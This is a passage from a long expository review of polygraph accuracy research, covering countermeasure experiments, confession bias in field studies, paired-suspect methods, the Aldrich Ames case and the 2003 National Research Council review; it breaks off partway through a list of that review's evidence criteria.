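Bradley and colleagues found a milder way to study real events. They asked 44 psychology students to write down a very embarrassing experience of their own that they would rather not tell anyone about. Thirty of them then took a CQT about their own story and denied it. Another 30 students truthfully denied someone else's story.

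Another 60 students took part in a mock murder. The guilty ones went into a room labelled as a hotel, shot a mannequin called Bob three times in the chest, stole $15 from his shirt pocket and hid the gun in a wastebasket. Students in all four groups could win $20 by passing the polygraph test.

Bradley and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between the real stories and the mock crime. They concluded that the results at least leave open the possibility of comparing mock crimes with real ones. Adding up the verdicts they published gives a less even picture:

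| | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 students denying their own story | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 30 students guilty of the mock murder | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 30 students denying someone else's story | 13 | 3 | 14 |
| 30 students innocent of the mock murder | 22 | 2 | 6 |

The results for liars were identical in the two situations, but truthful students were cleared much more often when the crime was staged. The difference was mostly in inconclusive results rather than false accusations, and it could be due to chance in groups this small. Still, critics of mock crimes would predict a difference in this direction, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the two situations are equivalent.

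Even the real events were very different from a criminal case. Students who failed lost only a bonus. The researchers left out the two most serious stories, about a rape and a suicide, because they might be too upsetting. They also noted that students who had written down their secret for the experiment were a little like suspects who had already confessed.

The experiment also compared examiners. Two police officers tested 40 of the students, and laboratory examiners tested the other 80.

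| | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police: 20 guilty students | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Police: 20 innocent students | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Laboratory: 40 guilty students | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Laboratory: 40 innocent students | 19 | 5 | 16 |

The police officers did not wrongly accuse anyone. They may have been more skilled, but Bradley and colleagues thought it more likely that comparison questions such as "Before the age of 18, did you ever steal any money?" are more worrying when a police officer asks them, so innocent students reacted more strongly to them and passed. If the same happens in real cases, laboratory experiments exaggerate the risk to innocent suspects. But these officers were asking about a pretend murder or an embarrassing secret, and in a real case their presence could make the question about the crime more frightening too.

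### Assigned guilt and chosen guilt

Gershon Ben-Shakhar, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was one of the researchers behind the experiment on policemen. In *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*, he lists four requirements for a convincing study. Researchers must know for certain who is guilty, and the examiner's judgement must be independent of the evidence of guilt. The people and situations must be representative of police use of the test. Finally, the lie must be real and the people tested must be anxious about the result. He found no study that met all four, with the possible exception of the one on policemen, whose sample was too small to generalise from.

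Random assignment meets the first requirement completely and makes it easy to keep examiners from knowing who is guilty. Ben-Shakhar describes an informal demonstration of why this matters, which the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast in 1986. The producers asked three polygraph examiners, separately, to find out which of four employees had stolen some photographic equipment, and gave each examiner a different name as the main suspect. Nothing had been stolen, but each examiner confidently concluded that his main suspect was lying. This error can't happen in a mock crime with blind examiners. Police examiners usually know the case before the test begins, so a laboratory accuracy rate leaves out this source of error.

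Honts and Reavy defend laboratory research partly by citing a 1999 review by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, who compared laboratory and field findings across many areas of psychology and found that they usually corresponded well. The review is a good reason not to dismiss mock crimes outright, but it is weaker evidence about the polygraph in particular, because the fear missing from an experiment may be part of what makes the test work or fail.

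An assigned thief also differs from a real one in ways that a larger bonus would not change. Real thieves decide to steal, and then decide whether to confess, refuse the test or take it. Those who take it may be unusually confident or skilled at lying, while those who expect to fail may drop out. Five of the seven policemen who cheated avoided the polygraph. If a coin toss had made them guilty in an ordinary mock crime, all seven would probably have taken the test.

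## Experiments with people trained to defeat the test

Volunteers in an ordinary mock crime learn how to commit the theft but get no help with the polygraph. A real suspect can read about the test beforehand or find someone to coach them. Some researchers have therefore coached guilty volunteers, or asked what they tried on their own, to see whether these efforts helped them pass. A countermeasure is anything an examinee does on purpose to change the result.

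### Why a comparison is open to interference

The comparison question test (CQT) and the concealed information test (CIT) both compare two sets of reactions. The polygraph records the size of a reaction but not its cause, and fear of being caught is only one possible cause. An examinee who can change one set of reactions without changing the other will therefore change the score.

The National Research Council divides countermeasures into drugs, physical methods such as deliberate movement, and mental methods such as relaxing or concentrating on something else. As with higher stakes, changing every reaction in the same proportion should make little difference to the score. If a drug flattened the reactions until they no longer differed, the result would be inconclusive rather than a pass.

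To pass, a liar has to tell the two kinds of question apart, control their reactions to at least one kind, and hide the effort from the examiner. In a CIT, only someone who knows the details of the crime can tell the questions apart, so innocent people can't selectively alter their reactions.

### Coached volunteers

In 1981 Lykken suggested that half of all liars should be able to beat the CQT if someone explained the theory and trained them in simple physical methods. The evidence at the time was contradictory. In an early experiment by Kubis, a small muscle movement cut the detection rate from 75% to 10%. When another researcher, More, repeated the experiment, the movement made no difference, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity* (1983).

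Charles Honts, a polygraph examiner who became one of the CQT's leading defenders, began studying countermeasures as a student. For his master's thesis, *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), he divided 48 psychology students into an innocent group and three guilty groups. Two of the guilty groups learned a physical method of defeating the test and when to use it. Students who passed earned credit towards their final grades. The examiner judged 52% of the students correctly and reached no verdict on 42%. Coached students were no more likely than the other guilty students to get a wrong or inconclusive verdict. But with so many inconclusive results and such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

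Later experiments had very different results. The Office of Technology Assessment described one by Honts, Raskin and Kircher in which 78% of the lying volunteers who used physical methods to defeat the test were classified as truthful.

The same three researchers published a larger experiment in 1994, with 120 people from the general community. They assigned 20 to be innocent and 100 to be guilty, and a research assistant trained 80 of the guilty volunteers. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, explain that the training in this series of experiments imitated a hostile intelligence service preparing its officers to get through security screening. About half of the trained volunteers passed, as Lykken had predicted, and mental methods worked about as well as physical ones. In a sample of 80, if the true pass rate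 were 50%, the observed rate could fall anywhere from about 39% to 61% by chance.

Coaching has also reduced the accuracy of the CIT, which many critics of the CQT regard as the better test. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) ran a mock crime with 40 people, all of whom could win money by appearing truthful. Some of those who knew the details of the crime learned how the test works and practised a physical or mental countermeasure, and others did not. The physical method reduced accuracy more than the mental one did.

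It is less clear why the coaching worked. The National Research Council complained that most of these studies recorded only the verdicts and did not check whether a method had changed the reactions it targeted. A coached volunteer might pass because the method worked as intended, or because having a plan made them less afraid of the machine.

Confidence can affect the result of a simple test. In an early laboratory study described by the Office of Technology Assessment, researchers gave volunteers a demonstration and told some of them that they had fooled the polygraph. On the next test, a form of CIT, 13 of the 16 volunteers who believed this escaped detection, compared with 1 of 16 in a control group. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether belief in the machine matters more generally. Bradley and Janisse, in the experiment that threatened students with electric shocks,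 also rigged the demonstration to make the polygraph look more or less accurate. The more accurate it looked, the better skin conductance separated guilty students from innocent ones. A study by Timm found no such effect.

### Attempts without coaching

Few criminal suspects have an expert to train them, so police have more reason to worry about what suspects try on their own. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) examined such untrained attempts among 65 volunteers from four mock-crime experiments. Of the guilty volunteers, 60% said they had tried to influence the test, mostly by relaxing or trying to control their breathing. These attempts had no detectable effect on the results, and none of the guilty volunteers who made them passed.

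The 2001 experiment by Honts and colleagues was much larger, with 192 volunteers. Half stole an envelope containing $1, and everyone could earn a $1 bonus by passing. Afterwards, 86 of the 96 guilty volunteers and 44 of the 96 innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure. Most of these were mental, such as a thief telling themselves they had taken the money only because the study required it.

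Guilty volunteers who tried to beat the test scored no differently from those who did not. But only 10 guilty volunteers had not tried, so the comparison group was small. The finding is more convincing alongside the 1988 results and those of Honts and Reavy, whose mock thieves also gained nothing from improvised attempts.

Innocent volunteers who tried to influence the test scored much worse than those who didn't. They averaged −3.91, on the deceptive side of zero, compared with +4.55, on the truthful side. Honts and colleagues concluded that innocent people reduce their chances of passing by trying to influence the test.

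That may be true, but the experiment did not assign anyone to use countermeasures. Innocent people who felt themselves reacting strongly to the accusation may have been the most likely to try them, and they would have scored badly anyway. The volunteers also described their attempts in the same debriefing where they learned their results, so those who failed may have searched their memories harder. To show that the attempts caused the low scores, researchers would have to randomly assign some innocent people to use countermeasures.

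Reading about the test seems to help liars very little. In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, Honts and Alloway (2007) gave half of their 40 volunteers a book explaining the CQT and possible countermeasures. These volunteers had the book for a week before taking a directed-lie version of the test. The book had no significant effect on accuracy, and people who reported using countermeasures tended to look less truthful. Each of the four groups had only ten people, so the experiment could rule out only a large effect.

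Practice may help guilty people beat the test more than information does. Rovner, Raskin and Kircher gave some volunteers detailed information about the CQT. They gave others the same information and two practice tests, and told them after each test whether they had beaten it. Information alone did not help guilty volunteers, but 25% of those who had also practised avoided detection. Innocent volunteers who had practised were harder to identify as innocent.

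Raskin regarded 25% as an upper limit, because real suspects would be far more motivated. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that strong motivation might also lead people to practise more. An experiment that gives everyone the same short training can't show which effect would be larger.

In another experiment, Dawson tested actors trained in "method" acting and told them to appear innocent. The test detected every guilty actor, despite their skill at controlling their emotions. But nobody had explained to them what makes a chart look truthful, so they may have acted convincingly in ways that didn't help them pass.

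### Drugs

The best-known positive result concerns meprobamate, an older tranquilliser. Waid and colleagues gave male students a CIT, which identified only 3 of the 11 guilty students who had taken the drug. Iacono, Boisvenu and Fleming (1984), in *Effects of Diazepam and Methylphenidate on the Electrodermal Detection of Guilty Knowledge*, then tested another tranquilliser and a stimulant on 60 male students. Neither drug made the test less accurate. In 1992 Iacono and others retested meprobamate at the same dose with a different mock crime. They found no effect, and not even a trend in the direction Waid had reported.

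Results with drugs and alcohol are just as mixed. A beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, had no effect on a CIT in the 1992 study. When Gatchel and colleagues tested the same drug, about a third of results were inconclusive, although few verdicts were wrong. Bradley and Ainsworth found that people who were drunk when they committed a mock crime were harder to detect later, but another research team did not find this effect.

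The National Research Council thought the published evidence suggested that drugs have little or no effect on the CIT, but considered it too early to conclude that drugs don't matter. Researchers had tested few drugs, only on students, and had not compared different doses.

### Whether examiners notice

Examiners have long replied that countermeasures hardly matter because they are obvious. *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures* (Honts and Hodes, 1983) collects several such statements from the professional literature. One examiner, Magiera, reviewed 100 cases in which he had found deception and reported that 90% of the suspects had tried to distort the recordings. His review can't show how many attempts he missed, or how often truthful people do the same things.

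Honts and Hodes tested the claim in two mock-crime experiments in which they knew who had used a physical method. Experienced examiners did no better than chance at spotting its use.

The 2001 experiment produced a similar result for improvised attempts. Three instructors from the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, where federal examiners trained, studied the charts and rated how likely it was that each volunteer had used countermeasures. Their ratings were almost unrelated to what the volunteers reported (the average correlation was −0.01), and the instructors agreed poorly with each other. Although 130 of the volunteers said they had tried countermeasures, the instructors made only 44 judgements of countermeasure use between them, and 21 of these concerned innocent people.

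These instructors saw only printed charts, whereas an examiner in the room can also watch the person. The volunteers' countermeasures were also mostly mental and may have left little trace. Even so, the result is a problem for examiners who treat suspected countermeasures as evidence of guilt. Honts and colleagues quote an Ohio police examiner who told a court in 1999 that countermeasures are "only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception", but nearly half of the innocent volunteers in their experiment had tried one.

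The mistake can do serious harm in employment screening. Several agencies told the National Research Council that they might treat someone who appeared to be using countermeasures the same as someone who failed the test. Since spies are rare, almost everyone an agency flags for countermeasures will be innocent of spying. Some will be nervous employees who used them because they feared a false result, and others will not have used them at all.

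Better equipment helps examiners detect physical countermeasures. In the study with the 78% false negative rate, examiners who had a separate recording of muscle activity detected countermeasures 80% of the time. The American Polygraph Association has required its members to use activity sensors since 2012, so a physical method that went unnoticed in the 1980s might be detected now. These sensors can't detect a purely mental method, and the National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can either.

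Examiners have also tried to make the test's format harder for guilty suspects to work out. Barland (1983), in *A Dual-Issue Test Format*, proposed placing a question about drug use in the middle of the list, partly to break up the alternating pattern of relevant and comparison questions. Barland acknowledged that nobody had yet validated the new format.

### How large the weakness is outside the laboratory

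Every experiment on coached liars has used a mock crime. Critics who doubt that mock crimes can establish the test's accuracy can't consistently use the 50% pass rate to estimate how many trained criminals or spies would pass. Defenders who cite mock-crime experiments in support of the test likewise have little reason to dismiss those that show a weakness.

Trained people might beat the test more or less often in the field than in the laboratory. A frightened suspect may react so strongly to the relevant questions that a technique learned in a calm laboratory is no longer enough. Real examiners are also experienced interrogators who want to catch liars, whereas many experiments used research assistants. A confession during the interview can settle the case whatever the chart shows. But a person with a career or their liberty at stake can prepare for months, while the volunteers in these experiments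 trained only briefly for a small reward.

Orne distinguished finding out what weakens a test from measuring its accuracy, and these experiments do the first. They give good evidence that some people can learn to pass a polygraph test while lying. The mechanism does not depend on the crime being real, since the scoring compares the same kinds of reactions in a police station as in a laboratory. But the experiments don't show how often trained people would succeed in a police station.

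Another limitation is that most of the evidence comes from Honts and his colleagues, whose choice of volunteers, training and scoring could affect all their results. They are unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated the effect of coaching, because they defend the CQT and would presumably have preferred to find that coaching fails. In 2003 the National Research Council called for independent confirmation from several laboratories.

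Since then, independent researchers have studied mainly the CIT. *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test* (2016) tested 20 innocent volunteers and 60 guilty ones, who used a physical countermeasure, a mental one or none. Skin conductance was more vulnerable than heart rate or breathing, and the physical method did more damage than the mental one. A score that combined these measures still separated guilty from innocent people, particularly when the guilty used the mental method. The result supports Honts's finding that the CIT is vulnerable, but also suggests that examiners can limit the damage by combining several measures.

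Elaad and Ben-Shakhar tested another defence against such training in *Countering countermeasures in the concealed information test using covert respiration measures*. They trained some of the guilty volunteers among their 64 participants to defeat the test, and hid breathing sensors in the seat and back of the examination chair so that the volunteers would not know what to disguise.

Countermeasures also worked against a version of the CIT that records brain waves. In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues measured the P300, a brain response to meaningful or unexpected items. Their test caught 82% of guilty volunteers who used no countermeasure but only 18% of those who used one. The two groups' reaction times differed on average but overlapped too much to reliably identify who was using the countermeasure.

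No independent laboratory appears to have repeated the 1994 CQT experiment with trained volunteers. The best-known figure on coaching, that about half of coached people beat the test, therefore rests largely on one group's work.

The open literature also lacks any study of people who are both highly motivated and extensively trained, the people intelligence agencies have most reason to fear. Some spies have passed real tests, but such cases can't show how much training contributed or how many other spies failed. The National Research Council thought secret research probably existed, but nobody told it of any, even in a classified briefing for some of its members.

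Examiners and their critics still disagree about how much this gap matters. In *The Polygraph*, a recent debate published by the British security research centre CREST, the psychiatrist Don Grubin defended the testing of convicted sex offenders in the UK. He said effective countermeasures take a lot of practice, and that examiners suspect countermeasures in about 5% of these offenders' tests. Attempts appear to be much more common among terrorist offenders. Former US government specialists check the tests for signs of countermeasures, and Grubin believes they catch most attempts, though probably not all.

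The psychologist Aldert Vrij replied that people can beat the test once they know how it works, and that testing the same offenders repeatedly gives them a chance to learn. His first claim goes further than the experiments support, since giving people only information about the test helped them little. But repeated testing with feedback is closer to the practice that helped some of Rovner's volunteers. Grubin's 5% doesn't settle the question, because it counts only the attempts that examiners suspect. If examiners recognise countermeasures no better than the instructors in the 2001 experiment did, the true figure could be much higher, and some of the offenders they suspect may not have used any.

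## Field studies of real suspects

Researchers have also estimated polygraph accuracy from police records of tests on real suspects, whose liberty was at stake. Honts (1996) observed that these estimates range from chance to near perfection. Much of the disagreement is about how to establish who lied.

### How researchers build a field study

In a field study, researchers usually ask a police force for its files on past polygraph tests and look for cases in which later evidence settled who was guilty. They give the charts to scorers who know nothing about the cases, then compare the scorers' verdicts with the evidence. The National Research Council found no study of criminal suspects that researchers had planned before the tests took place. The best studies relied on records that police had kept for other purposes.

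Honts lists four conditions for field studies that he thinks both sides of the dispute accept. The people tested should be suspects in real criminal cases, because the test may work differently on victims. Trained scorers should judge each case from the physiological recordings alone. Researchers should select cases systematically, for example by taking every case from a certain period, and never because the charts are clear or the examiner proved to be right. The evidence of guilt or innocence must not depend on the polygraph.

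The condition about independent evidence is the hardest to meet. Honts obtained the files of two Canadian police examiners, covering 41 suspects, and had evaluators rate how strongly the evidence other than the polygraph showed what had happened. On their seven-point scale, a murder confession that led police to the hidden body would rate 7, while an informant's unsupported statement would rate 1 or 2. For one examiner's cases, an experienced police investigator and a psychologist rated the files separately and agreed closely. Only 13 of the 41 suspects had strong confirmation, which required a rating of at least 5 and a confession from the culprit. Six of these 13 were innocent, cleared by someone else's confession.

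Blind scoring prevents the case file from influencing the scorer, but not the original examiner, who normally knows something about the case before the test begins. If the examiner's suspicions change how the suspect reacts, as Orne feared, the blind scorer will see the reaction without knowing what caused it.

### How confessions inflate accuracy

A field study that relies on confessions is prone to verification bias, because the polygraph result affects who confesses. When a suspect fails, the examiner can confront them with the chart and press for a confession, but a guilty suspect who passes seldom faces the same pressure. The study therefore includes many of the liars the test caught and few of those it missed.

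The National Research Council illustrates this with an imaginary city where 300 guilty suspects take the test. The test catches two-thirds of them, so 200 fail and 100 pass. Police obtain confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass.

| | Failed | Passed | Total | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |
| Those who confess | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
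| Those who never confess | 140 | 90 | 230 | 61% |

Researchers who rely on confessions will know about only 70 of these suspects. Since 60 of the 70 failed the test, the researchers will report a sensitivity of 86% when the true figure is 67%. If the test caught 80% of guilty suspects, 78 would confess and the apparent sensitivity would be 92%.

The size of the error depends on how much more often guilty suspects confess after failing than after passing. If the true sensitivity is *s*, and those who fail are *r* times as likely to confess, the apparent sensitivity is *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*). The council's example has an *r* of 3. Other values give these results:

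| True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity if *r* = 1 | If *r* = 3 | If *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 67% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% |

If only suspects who failed a polygraph test confessed, its sensitivity would appear to be 100% in a study based on confessions, however poor the test was. In 1991 Iacono described a thought experiment in which a test no better than chance looks highly accurate in such a study. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, objects that he seems to have chosen his assumptions to produce this result. Honts and colleagues also complain that critics treat the thought experiment as evidence.

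They are right that it can't show how large the bias is in real police work. But the arithmetic is sound, so nobody can convert a confession-based figure into an accuracy rate without knowing how often liars confess after passing the test, which police rarely have a reason to find out.

The same bias can hide false accusations. An innocent suspect is often cleared only when someone else confesses. If they have failed the test, detectives may stop looking for anyone else, which makes the real culprit less likely to confess. Innocent suspects who failed will therefore be under-represented among those known to be innocent, and specificity will look too high.

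Honts's files show signs of this kind of selection. For seven of his 41 suspects, no evidence confirmed guilt or innocence. The original examiner had judged six of them truthful and reached no verdict on the seventh, so none had failed. The six may all have been innocent, but if any had lied, a study restricted to confirmed cases would not have counted the error.

Blind scoring doesn't solve this problem, because the scorers read the same charts that helped decide whom police interrogated. In Honts's study, the original examiners' scores correlated at 0.91 with an independent scorer's, so a blind scorer will usually reach the original verdict. If that verdict also led to the confession, agreement between the blind scorer and the confession is weak evidence that the chart was accurate.

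### The Canadian federal police study

Patrick and Iacono tried to measure the polygraph's accuracy with evidence that did not depend on the polygraph. Their 1991 study covered 402 tests that Royal Canadian Mounted Police examiners had given over five years. Excluding inconclusive results, blind scorers correctly classified 98% of the guilty suspects but only 55% of the innocent ones.

Patrick and Iacono could independently verify the guilt of only 2% of guilty suspects, so the 98% figure remains fully exposed to confession bias. The size of that bias is unknown because nobody knows how much more likely guilty suspects were to confess after failing than after passing. If they were 10 times as likely, an apparent sensitivity of 98% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 83%. If they were 49 times as likely, the true sensitivity would be 50%.

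The result for innocent suspects is harder to dismiss, because confession bias normally makes the test look better than it is. But two other field studies had much better results. One was by Honts and Raskin and the other by Raskin and other colleagues, both published in 1988. Honts compared the percentage of correct verdicts in all three, again without inconclusive results:

| | Innocent: original examiner | Innocent: blind scorer | Guilty: original examiner | Guilty: blind scorer |
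|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honts and Raskin | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 96% | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| Patrick and Iacono | 90% | 55% | 100% | 98% |

Defenders of the comparison question test (CQT) wrote the two studies that found high accuracy for innocent suspects, and one of the test's main critics co-wrote the study that found low accuracy. The studies also used different cases and different rules for classifying suspects, so the results don't show that either side was biased.

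In Patrick and Iacono's study, the original examiners did far better with innocent suspects (90% correct) than the blind scorers (55%). The examiners may have drawn on what they knew about the case and how the suspect behaved, as those in the experiment on cheating policemen seem to have done. If so, the 90% measures the examiners' overall judgement, and the 55% is closer to the accuracy of the charts alone.

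Honts suggested that Patrick and Iacono had misclassified some suspects. He described a case that a Canadian police examiner had reported to him, in which a man was asked whether he had stolen a diamond ring. The man failed the test, then admitted that his brother had stolen the ring and that he himself had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted him as truthful because he had not stolen the ring. Honts would have counted him as deceptive because he meant to deceive the examiner.

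Honts has a point about this suspect, who had plenty to hide, but cases like his can't easily explain the gap between the original examiners' 90% accuracy on suspects classed as innocent and the blind scorers' 55%. The original examiner also failed him, so counting him as truthful adds an error for the examiner as well as for any blind scorer who failed him. The original examiners failed only about 10% of the suspects classed as innocent, so at most about 10% can have been people like him, while the blind scorers' error rate was 45%. Misclassification could explain the rest only if the examiners had passed many accomplices whose charts looked deceptive.

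Honts wanted to re-examine the original files to see how common such cases were, but Patrick and Iacono had not kept them, and the police detachments that owned the files refused to release them.

### Suspects caught without confessing

If confessions select the liars who are easiest to detect, guilty suspects caught in other ways should look less deceptive on their charts. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002) tested this prediction in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, using US Army criminal cases drawn from 3,349 polygraph examinations from January 1995 to February 1997. They scored the charts with an objective system based on breathing, skin conductance and blood volume, and found no significant difference between guilty suspects who had confessed and those who had not.

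This is better evidence than a thought experiment, because it comes from real suspects and the scoring did not depend on an examiner's opinion. If confessions had been much more common in cases with clear charts, the two groups should have differed. Krapohl and colleagues still advised caution about confession-based samples whose scores are more extreme than those of suspects in general.

But the suspects who didn't confess may also be unrepresentative. A failed test can lead detectives to search a suspect's home or question their friends, and what they find may prove guilt without a confession. Both groups would then contain too many people who had failed. Neither group includes the guilty suspects who passed and were never caught, who concern the critics most. The comparison is therefore evidence against a bias specific to confessions, but not against the wider verification bias that arises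 when test results guide investigations.

Honts found similar results in a much smaller study. Among 32 suspects with at least some confirming evidence, the strength of that evidence made no significant difference to their scores. Some of his comparison groups had only two or three people, so the study could have missed a large effect.

### Pairs of people who contradict each other

Avital Ginton, who led the experiment on the cheating policemen, developed a way to estimate accuracy without knowing who lied. In some criminal cases, police test two people with contradictory accounts, such as someone who reports an assault and the person who denies committing it. If exactly one of them is lying, an accurate test should fail one and pass the other, so if both pass or both fail, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

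If the test is right 80% of the time for liars and truthful people alike, and neither result influences the other, both verdicts will be right in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In either case one person passes and the other fails, so researchers should see this split in 68% of pairs. If they do, they can work backwards to an accuracy of 80%, assuming that the test is better than chance. They can also estimate the two kinds of error separately, because the test has misjudged the truthful person when both people fail and the liar when both pass.

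In 2013 Ginton used this method to estimate a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 83.5%, excluding the 20% of cases that were inconclusive. When every case needed a verdict, accuracy was 80% for both liars and truthful people. Mao and colleagues published another estimate from paired tests in 2015.

The method avoids confession bias because it does not use confessions, but it requires the two verdicts to be independent. They may not be, because an examiner who knows that the first person failed may expect the second to be truthful. In an extreme case, an examiner could toss a coin to decide the first person's result and then give the second person the opposite one. Every pair would have one pass and one failure, so the method would estimate 100% accuracy, although only half the verdicts would be right.

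The method also assumes that exactly one person is lying, but after a fight, both may lie about who started it. One member of a pair may also be an alleged victim, who might react strongly to the questions even when telling the truth, as Barland suggested.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection*, criticised Ginton's estimates but welcomed the attempt at a new method. Ginton (2020), in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, accused them of speculating and misunderstanding the data. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021), in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, rejected this reply and maintained that the estimates could not be trusted. A new study could address the problem of independence by using a different examiner for each person in a pair and not telling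 either examiner the other's result.

### Field studies of the concealed information test

The concealed information test (CIT) has a different weakness in the field. Honts and colleagues say that nobody has established its accuracy in real cases, and that the existing field data, including a 1992 study by Elaad and colleagues, indicate that it misses a high proportion of guilty suspects. Under the best laboratory conditions, it missed about 17% of guilty volunteers and wrongly identified about 4% of innocent ones as guilty.

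Confession bias can't explain this result, because it normally hides misses. More likely, real criminals don't notice or remember the details that examiners ask about. In a mock crime, the experimenters choose the details and can make sure that every thief sees them. Honts and colleagues point out that no theory predicts which details of a crime scene a culprit will remember.

Higher stakes may strengthen suspects' reactions to the details they remember, which would be consistent with orienting theory, but the field data contain no evidence that stronger reactions make up for the details they forget.

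### A spy who passed

Case reports can show that particular liars passed. CIA officer Aldrich Ames began spying for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985 and passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. After his arrest, the Senate Intelligence Committee examined how this happened in a November 1994 report.

In 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He said he was about to move to Rome and worried that someone might approach him there. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. In 1991 Ames reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test and called it incomplete, and a different examiner passed him four days later.

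The charts may have contained more evidence of lying than the verdicts reflected. When the FBI reread the 1986 charts in June 1993, it saw significant signs of deception on questions about leaking classified information, though the CIA examiner had apparently noticed none. But the FBI was already investigating Ames as a suspected spy. If its readers knew whose charts they had, their opinion is poor evidence of what a blind scorer would have found.

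Several current and former polygraph examiners told the CIA's inspector general that the problem was that their colleagues had been too friendly when testing Ames. They thought this left him with no fear of detection and made his reactions unreliable. This fits the theory that the CQT-style comparison of reactions depends on fear, but Ames recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he learned of the 1986 test. Even if they were right, a measure of accuracy in practice has to include tests by examiners who are too friendly.

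Ames said he used no drugs or special technique. The KGB had not trained him to beat the test and had only advised him to relax. He said passing in 1986 made him more confident in 1991, although he still thought of the test as "rolling the dice".

The 1991 result also delayed his exposure. A colleague had reported in 1989 that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means, and investigators knew he had bought a $540,000 house with no record of a mortgage. After he passed, they became less suspicious and put the inquiry on hold that autumn, partly because a report from Colombia seemed to confirm that his wife's family was rich. They returned to his finances in 1992 and found that many of his bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official.

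In 1988, before anyone reported Ames, the CIA began a year-long investigation of another officer, whom a colleague had reported for spending more than his salary could explain. This officer often had difficulty getting through routine polygraph tests. The investigation occupied the only investigator assigned to the search for the spy. The money turned out to come from the officer's spouse's inheritance.

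The Senate committee concluded that the polygraph "cannot be relied upon with certainty to detect deception". Ames's case establishes that, but it can't provide an error rate, because researchers would also need to know how many spies had taken the test and how many of them had passed. They know about Ames because other evidence exposed him, but they don't know how many spies passed and were never caught, or how many potential spies stayed honest because they feared the test. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year.

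To learn more from such cases, the National Research Council suggested that researchers collect the polygraph charts of spies who were exposed by other means and mix them with charts from randomly chosen employees in the same programmes. People would then score all the charts without knowing which were the spies'. The sample of spies would still be small and unusual.

It also suggested having actors take the test while posing as applicants for sensitive jobs, with some trained to lie and others to tell the truth. The examiners would believe the applicants were real, but the researchers would know who was lying. In another design, the examiner would see someone else's charts while the machine stored the suspect's own. If examiners were just as accurate with someone else's charts, their accuracy could not be coming from the polygraph.

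A simpler improvement would be for examiners to record when each confession occurred and whether they had first told the suspect that the chart showed deception. The council found no published studies that used any of these designs. It thought that agencies confident in the polygraph might consider it unethical to withhold real results from examiners, but noted that medical researchers had overcome similar objections to clinical trials.

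## The National Academies review of 2003

The most extensive review of polygraph research grew out of a dispute over whether the US government should test its nuclear scientists. The Department of Energy began planning its first polygraph screening programme in 1999, after investigators came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of spying for China. The department planned to test about 800 employees, but Congress extended the programme to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the following year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). Some employees at the weapons laboratories objected, and in 2001 Congress asked for a scientific review, which the National Research Council carried out under a contract with the department.

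The review committee had 14 members, mostly psychologists and statisticians. According to the National Research Council, none had done research on polygraphs. Over 19 months, the committee visited agencies that use the test and heard from people on both sides of the dispute, including Honts and Iacono.

### What Congress learned in 1983

Congress had looked into the same issue in 1983. That year President Ronald Reagan authorised federal agencies to require employees to take polygraph tests in leak investigations, and a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to review the evidence. The office compared 10 field studies of the comparison question test (CQT) with 14 mock-crime experiments. The first two columns below give its averages, and the other two are calculated from them.

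| | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Correct, dropping inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people, field studies | 86.3% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 89% |
| Guilty people, experiments | 63.7% | 10.4% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Innocent people, field studies | 76.0% | 19.1% | 4.9% | 80% |
| Innocent people, experiments | 57.9% | 14.1% | 28.0% | 80% |

The field studies had a higher share of correct verdicts mostly because the office counted inconclusive results as errors, and the experiments produced far more of them. Excluding these results almost eliminates the gap. Outright wrong verdicts were no more common in the experiments than in the field.

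Low stakes could still explain part of it, because volunteers who care little about either kind of question may react similarly to both, which makes a chart inconclusive. But examiners in real cases can also record more charts or retest a suspect until the result is clear, and some experiments did not allow this.

The office found some evidence for using the polygraph in criminal investigations and very little for using it in screening. Reagan rescinded his directive after the review and widespread protests, according to *A review of the polygraph* (2015).

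### How the committee chose its evidence

The National Research Council's committee collected 217 reports on 194 separate studies, whether or not a journal had published them. It set six minimum conditions:

- The report described the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it.
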